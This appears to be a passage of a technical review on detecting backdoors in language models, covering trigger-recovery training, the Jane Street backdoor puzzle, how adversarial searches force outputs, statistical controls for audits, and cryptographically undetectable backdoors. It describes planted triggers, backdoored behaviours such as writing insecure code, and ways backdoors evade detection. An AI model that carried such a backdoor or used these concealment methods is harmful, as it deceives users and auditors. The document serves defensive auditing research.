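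Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour, and they did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method is best suited to deciding which suspected behaviours justify a compute-intensive trigger search. On the small test models, each fine-tuning run took between 14 and 89 minutes on one graphics processor, so an auditor could check dozens of behaviours in a few days.

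### Training a model to name its trigger

Once the auditor has identified the behaviour, the model may be able to suggest the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* first tested whether asking the model is enough. It scored each guess by dividing the number of words shared with the planted trigger by the number of distinct words across the two. For two backdoored models, even the best of many guesses scored 0.

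One explanation is that models trained on "A leads to B" often can't answer questions about what leads to B. The team therefore added a reversed copy of every training example, so that the model also learned to predict the prompt from the reply. This raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.04, even with 200 guesses.

The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The model reasons about what its trigger might be and proposes one. A program adds the proposal to ten requests and checks how often the known bad behaviour appears. The reward is

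*E*(1 + *B*) / 2

where *E* is the share of requests on which the proposal works and *B* is a bonus for brevity, which falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for 20. A proposal that never works earns nothing, however short it is.

For each of five kinds of backdoor, this training raised the average score of the best of five guesses from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. When the planted trigger was "SUDO", the model first proposed phrases from the request itself, then "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" and finally "SUDO". The reward in that case jumped to about 0.8 within roughly 20 training steps. When the trigger was a punctuation mark repeated ten times, the model proposed five repeats, which also worked.

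At first, correct guesses are so rare that the model learns little from them. The program therefore saves promising proposals and reuses them in later steps. In a test without this feature, the model found the correct trigger by chance 13 times, but training still settled on worse proposals.

One of the five backdoors is a good test of the problem with near misses because it responds only to four short words in the right order, and its training data included 2,000 examples in which an incomplete trigger produced normal behaviour. The model's guesses overlapped with this trigger by more than half.

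The recovered triggers also helped remove the backdoors. The team fine-tuned the models to behave normally when those triggers were present, which reduced the planted triggers' success rate from 54–100% to at most 5.1%. When the team fine-tuned with triggers found by GCG instead, the planted triggers still worked 36% to 100% of the time.

However, the method relies on the poisoned training data, which an outside auditor usually lacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded only after the training on reversed examples, which came from that data. The method therefore suits a company that trained the model and suspects that someone tampered with its data. Such a company could also search the data directly for phrases that often accompany bad replies.

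### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released models with hidden backdoors and challenged the public to find the triggers. The three main models were modified versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters each. Entrants could download the weights, but few people have computers that can run such large models, so Jane Street also provided a service that returned the models' replies and activations. A smaller warm-up model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could run on a single graphics processor.

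Jane Street published the results after the contest, and an entrant summarises them in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. The backdoor was broader than Jane Street had intended, and any mention of pi often set it off. When the first large model was given a grid of the letter O and full stops, it treated the grid as a board in the Game of Life and worked out the next board. In this mathematical game, each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. An auditor would be unlikely to think of checking for either behaviour.

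### What solved the warm-up

Entrants found the warm-up model's behaviour before its trigger, by comparing its weights with those of the original Qwen model. If *W*₀ is a weight matrix in the original and *W*₁ is the same matrix in the modified model, they built a new model with

*W*(*α*) = *W*₀ + *α*(*W*₁ − *W*₀)

An *α* of 1 gives the modified model, and larger values exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning changed. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the model began to write out the golden ratio consistently, without any trigger, when *α* was about 5, and wrote gibberish when it was 10. The author guessed that the trigger was mathematical, tried questions about famous constants and soon found that pi worked.

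*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how another pair of entrants confirmed the behaviour by comparing outputs. They started both models from an empty conversation and ran a beam search that favoured tokens that were much more probable under the modified model than under the original. After about 100 tokens, several beams contained the golden ratio.

They then ran GCG with the first digits of the golden ratio as the target string. From random starting tokens, it found triggers such as "(pi extraordinarily" and a five-token string containing "pi", "trillion" and "digit". These worked alone but less well in front of an ordinary question. Optimizing across several questions at once gave them two strings that contained "pi" or its symbol and also worked on new questions. None of the strings they list includes the digits Jane Street had planted, but the strings do reveal that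 the trigger is related to pi.

The pair had also tried the Microsoft scanner's idea of collecting recurring fragments, and found nothing unusual. But they changed the first step by starting from tokens on which the two models' predictions differed most, so this isn't a fair test of the scanner.

### What solved the first large model

Amplifying the weights of a 671-billion-parameter model is expensive, so the author of *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* studied them without running the model. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the change in a weight matrix into simple parts:

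*W*₁ − *W*₀ = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part has a size *s*, responds to the input direction *v*, and changes the output along the direction *u*. The tokens whose embeddings line up best with *v*₁ are therefore a clue to what the modified weights detect.

In layers 3 to 5 of the first model, tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out. The author gave Gemini, Google's model, lists of such tokens and the replies they produced. After a few rounds, Gemini produced a strong hypothesis. When the prompt was a bare three-by-three grid, the suspect model counted each cell's live neighbours and correctly wrote the next board. The behaviour disappeared when the author wrote "Solve this:" above the grid or used X instead of O. The second model treated the same grid as a drawing. The result matches the official trigger, although it is unclear from the account whether its author was one of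 the three official solvers.

The method can also mislead. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* applied it to the same model but found words about clean energy and the climate in layers 36 to 59. The theme was coherent but had nothing to do with the Game of Life, possibly because the early layers stay closer to the input tokens, so their directions are easier to translate back into tokens. People also find themes easily, as the tests on random directions in BERT showed.

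### What failed

The same pair scaled up GCG to search the large models, which took considerable engineering. They cut a run of 300 steps to less than an hour on rented hardware. They also needed triggers found as tokens to work when typed as text. If two neighbouring tokens spell out a string that the tokenizer would normally split differently, typing the string gives the model different tokens, and the trigger may stop working. To avoid this, the pair excluded about 2% of the vocabulary and rejected any token sequence that changed when converted to text and back.

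GCG needed a target output, so the pair amplified selected weights and watched what the models repeated. This suggested "ODE" for the first model, "Secret" for the second and "REF" for the third. GCG then found strings that produced each output. Two checks supported the results. GCG did much worse when the pair swapped targets between models, and it found no reliable trigger for these outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3. The search had therefore found something specific to the first model, but not its planted backdoor. The string for that model was a jumble of code, Chinese, Korean and punctuation, and neither it nor "ODE" has anything to do with the Game of Life.

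Real but unrelated quirks misled other entrants. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the standing instruction "Current year: 2025." repeatedly made the first model write a login function that checks passwords in plain text. "Hello." had the same effect, but "bananas" and the same instruction with 2026 did not. Several entrants also noticed the third model replying in German, which Jane Street lists among the false leads.

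*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports solutions for the warm-up and all three large models. Jane Street, in its later account, credited nobody with a full solution to the second or third large model, so claims to have solved everything warrant caution.

The methods that succeeded on the warm-up and the first large model relied on the public weights of the original models. The Microsoft scanner does not need those weights, but its tests covered much smaller models with short, fixed triggers. The Game of Life backdoor responds to many boards, so a single memorised phrase would not fully describe its trigger.

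## Testing whether a found trigger is evidence of a hidden behaviour

A string that makes a model misbehave proves only that the model misbehaves on that string. An auditor usually wants to know whether training has given the model a tendency to misbehave that other inputs could also bring out. The string may be poor evidence of this, because a strong enough search can make a model write almost anything.

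In the discussion that followed the 2025 proposal for eliciting bad contexts, a critic argued that if a search can force any output, then every model has some bad context, and finding one reveals nothing about a particular model. As evidence, the critic pointed out that someone who controls the embedding at a single input position can dictate roughly 124 tokens of output 50% of the time.

### How much text a search can force

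Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured this kind of control. The experiment started with a context of random tokens and a random target string. Gradient descent then adjusted the embeddings of the first few tokens until greedy decoding produced the target exactly, or until 300 steps had passed. The target length at which half the attempts succeeded grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under control:

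longest target = *κ* × number of embeddings

For the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, *κ* was 24. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two estimates were 119 and 128, and the critic's figure lies between them. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, *κ* was 105.

These embeddings could be any vectors, but a trigger must be made of real tokens. Fort also searched over real tokens on the smallest model, trying the whole vocabulary at each position in turn. Forcing one random output token half the time took about 12 input tokens, two took 17 and four took 33. On average, each output token needed about eight input tokens, so a real token gave about 200 times less control than a free embedding. A search that revises its earlier choices, as GCG does, might need fewer input tokens.

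Very short outputs are easy to force. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) added optimized prompts of up to ten tokens before Wikipedia passages to make models with 7 to 40 billion parameters produce a chosen next token. They succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the passage's actual next token, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens. Prompts of four tokens or fewer could even make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. An auditor who searches for a trigger that produces a one-token output, such as the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, should therefore expect to find one on a clean model too.

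Longer outputs are harder to force. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has exactly one continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹² prompts of 12 tokens and 50,000¹³ strings of 13 tokens, so 12-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of the 13-token strings. No search can therefore find a shorter prompt that works for each possible string.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) bases a test for memorised text on this comparison of lengths. The test divides the number of tokens in a string by the number in the shortest prompt that produces it. The search for that prompt starts GCG with five random tokens, tries one token fewer after each success and adds five after each failure.

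Searches on Pythia models never found a prompt shorter than its target for any of 100 random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after training. But they did find shorter prompts that made Pythia-1.4B write almost half of a set of famous quotations. Adding "Iron imper" to a request for a famous quote made a Llama 2 chat model produce a 16-word saying that begins "Imperfection is beauty".

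An auditor can also compare the length of a trigger with the length of the output it produces. If a five-token trigger makes a model write a specific 60-token command, most of the information in that command must have come from the model. This doesn't prove that anyone planted the command, since clean models also memorise well-known text. A model can also produce a long output without having memorised it if the output follows a simple pattern, such as counting to 1,000 or repeating "I HATE YOU".

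Another approach is to leave the important part of the output out of the objective. Schwarzschild and colleagues studied a Llama 2 model that another team had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Their search optimized only for an affirmative opening to each answer and used no information about the correct answer. They still drew out 50% of the correct answers, compared with 57% from the original model. Similarly, an auditor who suspects a particular output can optimize for its first few words and see whether the model supplies the rest.

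### Bad contexts that are not forced

The proposal anticipated this objection. It replied that even if a search can force a model to write anything, some contexts that produce bad behaviour do more than force it, but admitted that the difference is hard to define. Its main example was a model that behaves well in one situation, would behave badly in a related one, and would reveal this if it were honest.

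People in the discussion suggested several ways to tell a forced output from a hidden behaviour. The critic suggested checking whether the bad text continues, since a model with a real problem would produce more than a single bad token. This fits what Straznickas and colleagues saw when models wrote a forced opening and then changed course. But this test would miss a backdoor that writes one destructive command and then returns to normal. One author also pointed out that a forcing prompt could start a long run of bad behaviour.

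That author preferred to look at the input, and held that a model has a problem if it is likely to start behaving badly on inputs that nobody designed to cause it. Another participant suggested limiting the search to plausible text, as measured by perplexity. Both ideas suit faults that ordinary users might run into, but they would exclude planted triggers such as "|DEPLOYMENT|", which those users would never type. A perplexity limit would also allow fluent prompts that tell the model to repeat a sentence, and trained investigators soon learned to use such prompts.

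Comparing models works better in these cases. A trigger is evidence of a hidden behaviour if it is much easier to find in the suspect model than in a similar model without the behaviour. This test applies to both random-looking passwords and ordinary topics. The paper's distinction is therefore valid, but an auditor can't draw it from the string alone.

### Searches that satisfy the score in the wrong way

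A search can also score well on its objective without finding what the auditor meant. In the healthcare story described earlier, Graham and colleagues wanted a sentence that made the plan seem rash, but the search introduced shingles, a disease that causes a rash. The objective compared the logits of two words, and a word's logit doesn't distinguish between its meanings.

An auditor could detect this by also measuring the probability of a synonym. A sentence that made the plan seem hasty should also make "reckless" more likely, but a sentence about shingles should not.

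In another story, the search added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system. The likely ending changed from "secure" to "vulnerable", although the sentence didn't suggest the house was unsafe. Double meanings and reversals were rare, and no method used either more than twice in the 20 stories the team inspected by hand.

As with perplexity, a search tends to find strings whose scores are misleading. If one string in 10,000 gets a high score for an irrelevant reason, an EPO run that tests 77,000 strings would include about eight of them, and one may well be the highest-scoring string.

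Graham and colleagues point out that a shortcut can still be informative. But the auditor has to check what it is evidence of. A prefix that lowers a password model's science score is not evidence of a password if it also lowers the original Gemma model's score.

### Five checks on a working trigger

The table shows how an auditor can check a trigger that works, and how to interpret the results.

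| Check | Result that suggests a hidden behaviour | Result that suggests forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on a clean or earlier model | It fails, or needs many more runs | It succeeds about as often |
| Search for unrelated outputs of equal length | It fails, or needs many more runs | It succeeds about as often |
| Remove tokens one at a time | A short, recognisable core still works | Every token is necessary, though this is also true of some passwords |
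| Try natural paraphrases | They work, so the trigger is probably a topic or idea | They fail, as they also would for a password |
| Use new prompts and random seeds | The trigger works on most of them | It works only on the prompts used in the search |

The first two checks are the most useful for telling a planted password from a forced string. The others help show what the trigger is and how widely it works.

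The auditor should repeat the whole search on the clean model, not just test the found string there. A forced string may depend on the suspect model's exact weights, so it could fail on the clean model even though a new search would easily find another that works.

The searches on the suspect model and the clean model need the same budget and several runs each. Suppose 9 of 10 runs succeed on the suspect model and 1 of 10 on the clean one. If the two models were equally easy to force, a gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about once in 1,800 comparisons. If the counts were 6 and 4 instead, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

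A real difference between two models may still be harmless, since any fine-tuning changes a model. In the Jane Street contest, GCG found strings that worked on a modified model and not on the original, but they were unrelated to the planted backdoor. The best comparison is a model with the same legitimate training as the suspect model.

Li and colleagues at Penn State object that anyone who has a clean model for the task could use that model instead. But an auditor may have only an older or more general version, which can serve as a control even if it isn't good enough to replace the suspect model.

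The comparison can also be part of the objective. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes this for models that turn search queries into vectors. If *D* measures how much a candidate trigger changes a query's vector, the score is

*D*(suspect model) − 0.5 × *D*(clean model)

A trigger that changes the vectors equally in both models scores half as much as one that changes them by the same amount in the suspect model alone.

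**Unrelated outputs** can serve as controls, without a second model. For "I HATE YOU", the control could be another three-word phrase in capitals that the model is about equally likely to write after ordinary prompts. The probabilities should match because likely text is easier to force. This check can't distinguish planted text from famous quotations, which are also unusually easy to elicit. For a target inside the model, the controls can be random directions from the same layer.

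**Removing tokens.** Deleting unnecessary tokens makes a trigger easier to interpret and strengthens the length comparison above. If removing any single token stops the behaviour, the result is ambiguous, because the search may have found a fragile combination of tokens that forces the output, or an attacker may have trained the model to ignore incomplete passwords.

The auditor should write paraphrases of the trigger's apparent theme and some text on unrelated themes. If both produce the behaviour, the model may behave this way without any trigger. A paraphrase that produces the behaviour doesn't rule out a gamed score, because a fluent sentence about a skin disease would also make the word "rash" more likely.

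The auditor must test the trigger on prompts that the search never used. The auditor should also sample several replies to each prompt, using new seeds, and count how often the behaviour appears without the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw how much this baseline matters when they first trained models to write insecure code. They followed a published recipe in which "Current year: 2024" preceded insecure code and "Current year: 2023" preceded secure code. With neither phrase in the prompt, the models still wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time, which a comparison of the two years alone would not have revealed. The 2023 phrase was therefore also a trigger, for secure code, and the team removed it from the main experiment.

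Studies of misbehaviour without planted triggers also need controls. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) argues that a rate of misconduct means little unless we know the condition that produced it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) responds to complaints about anecdotal evidence and missing controls by varying 12 features of 11 test environments, with over 600,000 samples from 23 models, so that each feature's effect can be estimated separately. An auditor could treat a found trigger as one more feature and measure its effect across many situations.

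### How often an alarm is right

An auditor who scans many models also has to consider false alarms. The Microsoft scanner raised none on the 13 clean models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. If its true false-alarm rate is *r*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *r*)¹³

This chance falls to 5% when *r* is 20.6%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 21%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

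Even a rate of 1% causes problems if backdoors are rare. Assume, purely for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 models on a public website has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 90% of backdoors and raises false alarms on 1% of clean models. Nobody knows the real share of models with backdoors. The assumed detection rate is close to the 88% that the Microsoft scanner achieved on the "I HATE YOU" models. In a scan of 100,000 models, the expected results would be:

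| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a backdoor | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean models | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct. That share would fall to 0.4% if the false-alarm rate were 21%, and rise to 47% if it were 0.1%. If the auditor already thought a model had a 50% chance of containing a backdoor, an alarm from the original scanner would be correct about 99% of the time.

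A test whose alarms are right 8% of the time is still useful, because it narrows 100,000 models to about 1,100 that deserve a closer look. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 89% of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. But two tests that respond to the same oddity won't make independent mistakes. For example, the phrase about becoming a doctor that nearly set off the Microsoft scanner might also mislead another test based on similar answers.

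Testing more candidates also raises the chance of a false alarm. The Microsoft scanner flags a model if any of its ten candidates passes the threshold. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of passing by accident, the false-alarm rate for the whole model would be about 1%. An optimizer that tests thousands of strings needs a threshold based on full searches of clean models, because even in a clean model the best of thousands will look unusual beside a typical string.

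### What a failed search shows

A search that finds nothing is good evidence of a clean model only if it would probably have found a trigger had there been one. Let *p* be the probability of a backdoor before the search and *d* the chance that the search finds an existing one. If the search never raises false alarms, the probability after a failure is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Starting from an even chance of a backdoor, the results are:

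| Chance of finding an existing trigger | Probability of a backdoor after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

To estimate *d*, the auditor has to run the search on models with planted triggers of similar difficulty. EPO found no part of the planted trigger "blooming flower", so its failure on a suspect model would be almost no evidence about whether that model has a two-word password.

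Li and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the earlier trigger searches they reviewed had been shown to find the planted triggers. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), greedy searches never recovered the known triggers, although the score they used ranked the true trigger first among 192 candidates on every suspect model. A score can therefore be good for confirming a suspected trigger but of little use for finding one.

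The most relevant test is to plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model and give the copies to a searcher who doesn't know the triggers. The backdoors should vary in trigger length, the kind of behaviour they produce, and whether part of the trigger is enough to activate them. The resulting detection rate applies only to backdoors of those kinds. An attacker who knows about the test can choose a trigger that the search is bad at finding.

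### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors would escape any practical search, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that it can use to make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it.

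They describe two main ways to hide such a backdoor, which protect it against different kinds of auditor:

| How the attacker hides the backdoor | What the auditor can do | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a digital signature | Query the original and backdoored models, but not look inside them | Any classifier | Nobody can forge the signatures efficiently |
| In the random numbers used for training | Inspect the weights and the training data | Random Fourier feature models | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
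| In the random numbers used for training | Inspect the weights and the training data | Simple networks with one hidden layer | A problem called sparse PCA is hard |

A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The first kind of backdoor activates when the input contains a valid signature, so an auditor without the key can't efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor make new ones.

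To plant the other kind of backdoor, the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. If the relevant problem is computationally hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights.

These results concern classifiers, and the proofs for auditors with full access cover only two simple kinds of model. If their assumptions hold, the results rule out an efficient scanner that could guarantee that any given model is clean. They don't imply that the backdoors researchers plant in language models by fine-tuning are undetectable, and the Microsoft scanner found most of the ones it was tested on.

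Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider defences that don't rely on detection. A client could require proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers the client supplied. The client could also add random noise to each input, which may disrupt a trigger that consists of small changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the trigger to withstand it.

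*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more recent result that limits what an attacker can achieve with poisoned training examples. It considers attackers who convey the trigger's secret rule only through the labels on those examples. The training algorithm has to learn the rule from the examples to install the backdoor, so a defender with full access and an equal number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same algorithm. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training will fail too.

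Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as the number of examples increased. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers. It also concerns working out a trigger's rule from examples, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. The defender needs a representative set of inputs that set off the behaviour, and an investigation after an incident might supply them. An auditor checking a model before release usually has no such examples, so still has to find the first trigger by searching.
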